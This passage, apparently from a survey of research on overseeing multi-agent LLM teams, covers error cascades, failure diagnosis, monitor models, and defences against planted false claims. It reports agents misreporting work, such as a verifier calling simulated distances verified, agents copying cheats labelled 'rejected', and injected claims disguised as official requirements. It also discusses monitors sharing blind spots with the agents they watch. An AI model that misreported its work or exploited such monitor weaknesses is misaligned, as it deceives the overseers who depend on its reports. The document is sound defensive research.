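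Liu and colleagues also tested whether knowing the structure helps a model diagnose a failure. They scored the diagnoses with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each of the 14 types of failure, it combines the share of cases the model finds with the share of its reports that are right, then averages the results.

| Runs | Model | Log only | Log and information about the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
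| 851 natural runs | gpt-mini | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| 851 natural runs | gpt-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| 961 runs with inserted faults | gpt-mini | 0.304 | 0.321 |
| 961 runs with inserted faults | gpt-5.4 | 0.320 | 0.356 |

With the extra information, the small model's score doubled on the natural runs and came close to the large model's score without it. The other gains were much smaller. Liu and colleagues think the large model can work out more of the structure from the log alone.

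Along with the name of the structure, the model received a description of its typical problems and the rate at which each type of failure had occurred in 400 earlier runs. If MetaGPT often departs from its specification, those rates would lead the model to predict this failure in every blackboard run, whether or not the blackboard causes it. This could explain why the gain was much larger on the natural runs than elsewhere.

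Liu and colleagues built all four structures in LangGraph, with the same log format and neutral agent names, to separate structure from framework. They collected 102 runs of each structure. A model identified the structure correctly in 76.5% of these runs, compared with 93.8% of the natural ones, and did worst on blackboards, at 56.9%. This shows that logs contain traces of a team's structure that don't come from a particular framework. However, the diagnosis scores cover only the other two sets of runs, so the controlled runs don't show that knowing the structure improves a diagnosis.

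An overseer can use the typical failures as a checklist of where to look first, but the list isn't yet reliable enough to rule out other causes.

### Is there time to act?

Errors often occur well before their results become visible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced 95 failed runs, most of them from Who&When. In the Who&When runs, the error typically entered about 18% of the way through, and the failure typically became visible about two thirds of the run later. The median gap was 18 steps in Magentic-One and 5 in CaptainAgent.

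The information needed to stop the failure was usually there as well. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed. This is what happened to that evidence:

- **Never mentioned:** In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but didn't refer to it.
- **Mentioned but not used:** In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier noted that some distances were only simulated, then reported the gyms at those distances as verified.
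- **Used:** In 7 runs, an agent acted on the evidence, but the run failed anyway.

An agent or tool explicitly reported a problem in 29 runs (31%). The agent that had made the error or its orchestrator reported it in 17 of these runs, a tool or verifier in 9, and another agent in only 3. Detection was more common in Magentic-One (41%) than in CaptainAgent (25%), because Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a progress record that reveals loops.

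Agents responded to problems in 34 runs, usually by retrying or replanning. None of these responses fully removed the error. The new plan often changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form. An overseer who sees the orchestrator notice a problem and replan shouldn't assume that the team has fixed it.

The sample contains only failed runs, which makes agents look worse at recovery than they are. If a team noticed an error and fixed it, the run probably succeeded and was therefore excluded. The 31% is the detection rate among failed runs, not the overall chance that a team detects an error. The researchers also used a language model for all the tracing. They checked by hand the 11 cases in which it placed the error later than the human labels in Who&When did, but have not yet done a broader human check. The model classified the error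 as one a human reviewer could have caught in 31 of the 95 runs, but no run included a human, so the study couldn't test this.

### Warnings during a run

An overseer can't read every step of every run, so researchers are developing models to read the steps and raise an alarm when something goes wrong. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, to read a run as it unfolds. After each step, it either lets the team continue or names a faulty step and agent. Unlike the methods tested on Who&When in 2025, it isn't told whether the run will fail.

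Training had two stages. In the first, the model compared pairs of unfinished logs that were identical except that one included the decisive error as its last step. It learned to let the shorter log continue and to raise an alarm on the longer one. In the second, it was rewarded for naming the agent responsible and choosing a step close to the decisive error. The data included about 2,300 successful and failed runs from mathematics, programming and general tasks.

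On runs held back from training, the trained model identified the exact step in 59.5% of failed runs and raised a false alarm in 2.4% of successful ones. The best general model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found the step almost as often (54.0%) but raised false alarms in 43.2% of successful runs. Among 900 successful runs, an overseer would get about 22 false alarms from the trained model and 389 from DeepSeek, enough that people would probably start to ignore DeepSeek's alarms.

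Performance was much better on mathematics (77 out of 100) and programming (79) than on general tasks (49), which include web research. These overall scores account for both missed errors and misplaced alarms. The report on batteries would count as a general task.

The false alarm rate may also be higher in practice. Zhang and colleagues removed successful runs from their data if a tool call was invalid or a step strayed from its stated aim. The test therefore doesn't show whether the auditor would interrupt a team that makes a small mistake and fixes it, as real teams often do.

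On Who&When, the trained model named the right step 58% of the time, compared with 38% for GPT-4.1. But the reported percentages don't fit the same number of runs for every model. They would fit 15 right steps in 26 runs for the trained model and 16 in 42 for GPT-4.1, as if each score covered only the runs in which that model raised an alarm. If so, the trained model raised fewer alarms but didn't find more errors.

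Such an auditor also depends on what the log contains. If the researcher logs only "14%" without the table, the auditor has no more reason to doubt it than the analyst does. The training data mixes several frameworks, and the results aren't broken down by structure, so they don't show whether early warning works better in a chain or under an orchestrator.

### Do better summaries help people understand a failure?

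After an alarm, the overseer still has to work out what happened. For *DiLLS*, Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight developers of agent teams about how they do this. The developers usually start by working out how the team approached the task, then look for the behaviour that caused the failure, and then read the surrounding messages to understand why it happened. All eight found the first step mentally demanding. Some took notes to reconstruct the team's plan, and one had to infer whether the agents had followed it, because the log didn't record this.

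Related events can also be far apart in a log, and a failed action may not matter if a later one made up for it. An overseer therefore can't diagnose a failure from a single alarming line.

Sheng and colleagues built a tool in which a language model summarises a team's run at three levels. The top level shows the overall plan and how it went, the middle level shows the individual actions and their results, and the bottom level shows the original log. Twelve developers examined a faulty team using both this tool and a simplified version with only the basic log. With the summaries, they found more errors and reported less mental effort.

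This seems to conflict with the experiments on Magentic-UI, where a better display made people faster but not more accurate. The results probably differ because the tasks did. The developers knew that the team was faulty and had to find out what was wrong, while the users of Magentic-UI had to decide whether there was an error at all. Summaries may therefore help with diagnosis without helping people notice a silent failure. The model that writes the summary may also leave out the one line that contradicts the team's answer.

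All the teams in Sheng and colleagues' study had a central orchestrator. Such a team's work may be easier to summarize, because the plan and the assignments are in one place, while a flat group's plan may be scattered over many conversations. To test this, researchers could plant the same misread growth rate in a chain, a star, a flat group and a blackboard, and ask reviewers to decide whether each report is right and where the error began. The reviewers would need equally detailed logs and equal time for each structure.

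## What stops a cascade, and at what cost?

In experiments, software can stop most cascades if it blocks false claims instead of only labelling them, and if it has access to evidence that the fault hasn't affected. It can intervene on a single claim, a whole message, a link between agents, an agent, or the entire run. Narrower interventions preserve more of the team's correct work but require more checking. There is much less evidence on how well people can intervene.

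### Checking each claim before delivery

Xie and colleagues built a software layer that reads every message between agents before delivery and leaves the team's connections unchanged. It keeps a record of earlier claims, where each came from, and which other claims it supports or contradicts. The record separates confirmed claims from unverified ones. Each new message goes through four steps:

1. A language model splits the message into claims small enough to check one at a time. "Home batteries grew 14% last year, mostly in Germany" becomes one claim about growth and one about Germany.
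2. A smaller model compares each claim with the confirmed ones. It marks the claim green if it follows from them, red if it contradicts them, and yellow if they don't settle the matter.
3. The layer verifies some or all of the yellow claims by searching a knowledge base and asking a language model to judge the evidence.
4. If any claim is red, the layer holds the message and returns it to its author with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it removes the claims that are still red and delivers the rest, so that the team doesn't get stuck.

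The third step has three settings. The strict setting verifies every yellow claim, and the balanced setting verifies only those from hubs, such as orchestrators and summarisers. The fast setting forwards yellow claims unverified, with a warning label, and keeps them off the confirmed list.

Suppose the record contains nothing about growth when the researcher reports 14%. The fast setting labels the figure and lets it through. The balanced setting also lets it through, but checks it if an orchestrator later repeats it. The strict setting looks the figure up immediately and, if the knowledge base includes the trade association's table, sends the message back.

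Xie and colleagues tested the layer on one chain, one flat group and one star, using the planted claims from their injection experiments. They compared it with self-reflection, in which each agent reviews its own output before sending it, and with two other guards. These are averages over all three frameworks and three ways of wording the false claim:

| Defence | Uninfected outputs | Usable and uninfected | Tokens per safe run | Seconds per safe run |
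|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim checks, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim checks, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim checks, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

The 32% for self-reflection comes mostly from the plainly worded claim, which few teams believed anyway. When the claim was presented as an official requirement or a security matter, self-reflection kept only about 6% of outputs uninfected, while the claim checks kept 86% to 93% uninfected. An agent that has accepted a claim has little reason to reject it when it rereads the same context.

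The token figures also make self-reflection look more efficient than it is, because they cover only the runs that ended safely. If failed runs used as many tokens as safe ones, and a user could recognise the failures and repeat those runs, each safe result would take about $12{,}749 / 0.32 \approx 40{,}000$ tokens with self-reflection and $21{,}227 / 0.88 \approx 24{,}000$ with the fast setting.

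The strict setting used 2.7 times as many tokens as the fast one and gained only five percentage points on average. The gain was larger in the star, LangGraph, when the false claim was presented as an official requirement. The fast setting then kept 58% of outputs uninfected, the balanced setting 86% and the strict setting 85%. Checking only the hubs' claims therefore worked as well as checking everyone's, but it saved almost no tokens, probably because most messages in a star pass through the hub. For the security version, all three settings kept 77% of outputs uninfected, so the remaining failures probably had a cause other than a lack of verification.

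How well the layer works depends on the evidence it can search. The researchers built the knowledge base themselves, and a team working on a new question may have nothing comparable. All these runs also contained a planted claim. In ordinary use most messages contain no such claim, so wrongly blocking correct messages would matter more.

### Detection without blocking

To find out which parts of the layer matter, Xie and colleagues removed them one at a time from the strict version.

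| Version | Uninfected outputs | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting into claims | 40.0% | 11,663 |
| No screening or verification | 14.4% | 14,708 |
| No blocking or sending back | 3.1% | 34,991 |
| No defence | 2.2% | 7,365 |

Without blocking, the layer still checked claims and used almost five times as many tokens as an undefended team, but it protected almost no outputs. This suggests that the fast setting works mainly because it blocks contradictions, not because agents heed its warning labels. Vaid's agents likewise often copied cheats labeled "rejected".

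Any yes-or-no outcome with a 40% success rate has a standard deviation of about 49 points. The paper treats the 40.0% result as unstable because of this standard deviation, but it doesn't show whether a repeat would give a similar result.

The two rival guards blocked too much. AGrail accepts or rejects whole messages, so rejecting one for a single false claim also loses the true claims in it. The control-flow guard checks each handoff against a list of permitted routes and looks for another route if it rejects one. Most of both guards' apparent success came from runs that ended without a usable report, which count as uninfected. When the false claim was presented as an official requirement in the flat group, 89% of outputs were uninfected with AGrail, but none were usable.

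For the battery team, AGrail might stop the 14% figure by rejecting the researcher's whole message, including correct price and sales figures that the analyst needs. However, Xie and colleagues adapted both guards to this task, so the results may understate how well the guards can perform.

### Adding a reviewer or replacing an agent

Huang and colleagues tried two simpler additions. The Challenger is a paragraph in every agent's instructions that allows it to question what it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects errors. These are the programming scores for Self-collaboration, a chain of three GPT-3.5 agents:

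| | Neither | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Faulty agent with rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

The often-quoted recovery of 96.4% comes from the second row, where the faulty agent lowered the team's score by 32.9 points and the two additions together restored 31.7 of them. With altered messages, the additions recovered 93% of the loss.

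The Challenger achieved most of this without an extra agent, which suggests that the tester could already recognise many of the errors but had not been told to object. Reviewing is also easier in programming, because a reviewer can usually find a bug from the code and the problem alone, whereas an Inspector that reads only "the market grew 14%" has nothing to check the figure against.

A reviewer can't correct an agent that has stopped responding. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) replaces failed agents, a process called role failover. Each agent has a proxy, a small program that handles all its messages and has other agents' work reviewed against the requirements of their roles. If the work falls short, the proxy requests another attempt. After too many attempts, or if the agent doesn't answer in time, a separate meta-agent creates a replacement with a refined description of the role.

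The next table shows accuracy on web programming tasks, with all agents running on GPT-4.1-mini. "Garbled" means the researchers randomly replaced, deleted or shuffled words.

| Fault | Inspector and Challenger | MA-Mesh |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 60% |
| Some agents stop running | 6% | 54% |
| Garbled instructions | 12% | 53% |
| Garbled outputs | 14% | 54% |
| All three | 0% | 50% |

MA-Mesh also designs its own workflow, which probably explains part of the gap. But it also helped when Lee and colleagues added it to an existing workflow, MetaGPT. On a second set of programming tasks, MetaGPT's accuracy when agents stopped running rose from 7% to 67%.

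The system needed both peer review and failover. With all three faults on the web tasks, its accuracy fell from 50% to 18% without peer review and to 4% without failover. The full system cost $0.17 in model calls and took 4.5 minutes, compared with $0.20 and 8.3 minutes for the Inspector and Challenger. Some of the time saved came from running agents in parallel.

The design assumes that the proxies and the meta-agent never fail. A replacement can restore a missing researcher but may not correct a misreading, because a new agent with the same model and the same table could easily pick the wrong row again.

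### Sending a message again or fetching new evidence

Lost messages and wrong content need different repairs. Zhou and colleagues compared two kinds of protection in 1,098 runs. The first resends missing messages and ignores duplicates. The second checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and returns to the source if it isn't.

Of 106 runs that failed without protection, resending and duplicate control rescued 72, and evidence checks rescued the other 34. Each run could be rescued by only one of these two protections. Resending and duplicate control raised success from 0% to 100% when messages disappeared or arrived twice, but did little when evidence was incomplete or altered. Evidence checks raised success from 56% to 100% for incomplete messages, which often cause silent failures, and from 50% to 100% for messages with altered identities.

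The evidence checks depend on a fault-free route back to the source. Zhou and colleagues tested this by letting the same fault affect more and more of the routes. Each cell shows the number of successful runs out of 18, first without protection and then with both kinds of protection.

| Where the fault strikes | Chain | Chain with a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence handoff only | 0 → 18 | 18 → 18 |
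| First handoff and the messages sent to repair it | 0 → 0 | 18 → 18 |
| Every route for the evidence | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

If the researcher's 14% is a transmission error, the verifier can reopen the table and get 4%, unless the connection to the table also turns 4% into 14%.

In runs without faults, checking first and fetching new evidence only when something looked wrong saved two web requests per run compared with always fetching it. That was 15% of all requests in the chain and 13% in the workflow with a bypass, and it did not reduce success. But the check may miss some faults, such as a wrong number that is plausible.

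### Fixed rules and false alarms

A team can also check handoffs without a language model. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, describes a commercial system that compares each handoff with a contract, which lists facts and limits that the work must conform to. The system can require a customer number to stay the same throughout, cap a discount, or check a payment against an insurance policy. In one test, it stopped a payment of 1,310 euros when the policy allowed 810.

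The evaluation used six simulated workflows, including invoicing, hospital triage and insurance claims, with 6 to 15 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The first version of the paper reported improvements in all six, but an audit then found that the scoring had counted some early stops as successes even when nothing was wrong.

Elina reviewed all 94 stops by hand:

- 45 stopped the error that the experiment had inserted.
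- 13 stopped a real error that it had not inserted.
- 1 was a justified request for help.
- 35 (37%) were false alarms.

If false alarms count as failed work, the system did worse than having no guard in four of the six workflows. In hospital triage, 17 of 22 stops were false alarms. Most of the false alarms overall came from the software around the rules. In 22 cases, a safety mechanism kept its state from earlier runs, which made the checks too strict. In eight, the system treated a valid empty answer, such as a patient having no known allergies, as missing information.

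Fixed rules therefore give the same verdict every time, even when it is wrong. The developer has since corrected the faults and replayed the saved outputs, but has not yet rerun the live experiments.

Stopping early can save money because later agents never run. Among runs that finished or stopped for a good reason, model costs fell by 47% in invoicing and 53% in insurance, but hardly changed in software development. False alarms also save money, but they abandon correct work.

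A contract could prevent the battery team from changing a growth rate between the table and the final report, but only if someone had already entered the right rate as the reference.

### How soon should a correction arrive?

An early correction leaves less to repair. Xie and colleagues found that 1.0 rounds of contaminated work had accumulated before a correction at step 2, 2.9 before one at step 4 and 3.9 before one at step 6. This count would rise with delay even if a late correction worked perfectly, so it doesn't measure how hard the contaminated work was to remove.

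Vaid's warnings are better evidence that timing matters, because they had much less effect once the system had accepted a cheat. In the battery team, correcting the 14% figure before the analyst uses it means changing one number, while correcting it after the editor has finished also means finding every forecast and recommendation that depends on it.

A late correction may even cause new errors if it responds to an old message. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studies this in a mathematical model where each agent holds a number and a verifier pushes it towards the true value. In the simplest case, without influence from colleagues, the error $e$ follows

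$$e_{t+1} = e_t - \beta\,e_{t-\delta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the correction and $\delta$ is the delay in rounds. The error dies out only if

$$0 < \beta < 2\sin\frac{\pi}{4\delta + 2}$$

The limit on $\beta$ is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.62 for two and 0.28 for five.

Suppose the estimated growth rate starts at 14%, the true rate is 4%, and the verifier responds to the estimate from two rounds earlier. With $\beta = 0.8$, the estimate goes from 14% to 6%, then to −2% and −10%, because the verifier is still correcting the original 14% after the agent has revised it. The estimate later rises to 25%, and the swings keep growing. With $\beta = 0.3$, the estimate dips to about 1% and then settles at 4%.

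It isn't clear that language model agents behave this way. A model that reads "the table says 4%" can just write 4%. Itkin found overshooting in experiments with six models, but a program calculated the corrections from the formula and the agents were instructed to follow it. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a five-round delay, estimates swung to both sides of the truth in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, compared with at most 4% without a delay. A separate study with 400 factual questions and a language model as verifier was inconclusive, largely because agents often declined to answer. The paper's original title presented instability as a finding about language model agents, but the September revision limits the claim to the mathematical model.

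One low-overhead precaution is to state in each correction which version of a claim it addresses. An agent that has already changed its figure can then ignore the correction.

### Where should a limited number of checkers go?

Itkin also proposes a method for choosing which agents get a checker when there aren't enough for everyone. The method adds one checker at a time, always where it most reduces a measure of how strongly random errors persist in the network. This guarantees at least $1 - 1/e \approx 63\%$ of the largest reduction possible with that number of checkers.

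In an example with 15 agents in three tightly connected groups, eight checkers placed by the method reduced the measure from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement reduced it to 2.5, and placing checkers at the agents with the most links reduced it only to 2.9. The method put one of its first three checkers in each group. The agents in this network had nearly the same number of links, so link counts were a poor basis for choosing among them.

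The result suggests that a large team made up of several groups should spread its checkers out. It doesn't contradict the case for putting a checker at the hub of a star, where one agent handles all the traffic. But Itkin hasn't tested the placement method on language model agents, and the method assumes that agents influence each other equally in both directions, which is rarely true between an orchestrator and its workers.

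### What can a person do in each structure?

Software made every intervention in the experiments described so far in this section. A person could make many of the same interventions, but the team's structure determines which are practical.

| Structure | Possible intervention | What it leaves behind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Hold a handoff | Errors already passed further along | Researchers have tested automated versions |
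| Hierarchy | Inspect or pause the hub | Instructions that workers have already received | Automated checks of a hub's claims worked in LangGraph, but this didn't test a pause |
| Flat group | Cut an agent's links | Copies held by its colleagues | The automated G-Safeguard system usually reduced spread |
| Blackboard | Freeze it or restore an earlier version | Copies in agents' contexts | One real incident, not a controlled test |

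A chain is the simplest topology to intervene in, because nothing reaches the next agent until the current one hands over its work. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an automated supervisor pauses each handoff in a fixed sequence of agents and can pass the work on, return it for revision, or add a note for the next agent. A person could make the same three choices, and Elina suggests sending blocked handoffs to a human reviewer.

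That reviewer could have many stopped runs to check. In the *Maat* experiments, the system stopped 94 of 174 guarded runs, and 35 of those stops involved correct work. Ordinary work should trigger fewer real alarms, because the experimental runs contained many inserted errors, but it could trigger just as many false ones.

In a hierarchy, the best time to pause the orchestrator is after the workers have reported and before it sends new instructions. A person can then compare the reports with the plan in one place. Workers that are already running don't stop when the orchestrator does, so any correction has to go to each of them as well.

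A flat group leaves much less time to intervene. In the spread model, most of a five-agent group holds the false claim after two rounds, so cutting the researcher's four outgoing links then would probably be too late. Stopping all messages and asking each agent to look up the growth rate separately would be safer. The team would lose the benefits of communication for that step, but the person could compare five answers that no longer influence one another.

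On a blackboard, a person can first stop agents from writing to it, which keeps the evidence in place while they look for the error. Restoring an earlier version is more drastic. If the team has added 30 entries since the researcher posted the 14% growth figure, restoring the version before that post deletes all 30, including any unrelated to growth. A record of which claims depend on which others would let the person remove only the affected entries.

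Agents also remember what they have read. If the analyst still has 14% in its context, it may write the figure back onto a clean board, so whoever restores the board should also correct or restart the agents that read it. Agents may even build a new board, as they did after OpenAI's repairs erased their message board in July 2026.

Some actions can't be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which studies how users can change an agent's task while it is running, concludes that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility". The team can restore an old draft of the battery report but can't take back a copy the client has read. An overseer with little time should therefore give priority to holding irreversible steps, such as sending the report or deleting files.

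Any of these interventions can also apply to the whole run. *MAS-Gate* (2026) uses an automated editor that can rerun steps or change the workflow, whereas simpler methods only correct or reject an agent's output. Rerunning a step is useful if the error came from a chance mistake or a temporary fault, but not if the source table is wrong, because every new attempt starts with the same error.

*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) gives some evidence on how people handle such changes, although it studied planning rather than error containment. Participants could edit a team's plan directly or describe changes in words. For changes to the plan's structure, seven preferred direct edits with help from a language model, six preferred some form of written feedback, and none preferred editing entirely by hand. General written feedback took the least effort to give but left the most to check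 afterwards, which could be a problem during a cascade. A person can quickly type "fix the growth rate everywhere", but then has to check that the agents found every instance.

### Supervisors with the same blind spots

A supervisor adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the workers. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues that supervisory models can inherit the same biases as the agents they monitor because they are often built similarly. Several supervisors may also start to agree with one another and then fail together. The argument is conceptual, and the paper does not test it with an experiment.

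Suppose the researcher is wrong 20% of the time and a reviewer misses 10% of those errors independently. Only $0.20 \times 0.10 = 2\%$ of answers are then wrong and undetected. Now suppose the reviewer shares half of the researcher's blind spots and misses every error of that kind. The figure becomes

$$0.20 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.10) = 11\%$$

A second reviewer with the same blind spots would lower this only to about 10%.

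A reviewer can be useful even when it runs on the same model as the agents it reviews. In Huang and colleagues' chain, every agent ran on GPT-3.5, but the Inspector recovered most of the lost performance because the researchers had made only one agent faulty and the Inspector had not received the faulty instructions. The reviewer doesn't have this advantage when all agents, including the reviewer, misread a table for the same reason.

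Using a different or stronger model in the proxies may help. On one set of programming tasks with garbled outputs, Lee and colleagues changed only the proxies' model and left the workers on GPT-4.1-mini. Accuracy rose from 68% to 79% with o4-mini and to 86% with Gemini 3 Flash. Both are reasoning models, so the gain may come from their greater ability rather than from a tendency to miss different errors than the workers do.

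Bisconti and colleagues recommend using several kinds of oversight signal, observing the team in more than one way, and giving different supervisors separate authority. In the battery team, one checker could compare figures with the original table and another could look for unusual traffic between agents, with neither relying on the orchestrator's summary. A human overseer also needs to be able to open the table, because a person who reads only the orchestrator's account of the growth rate depends on the agent they are supposed to check.
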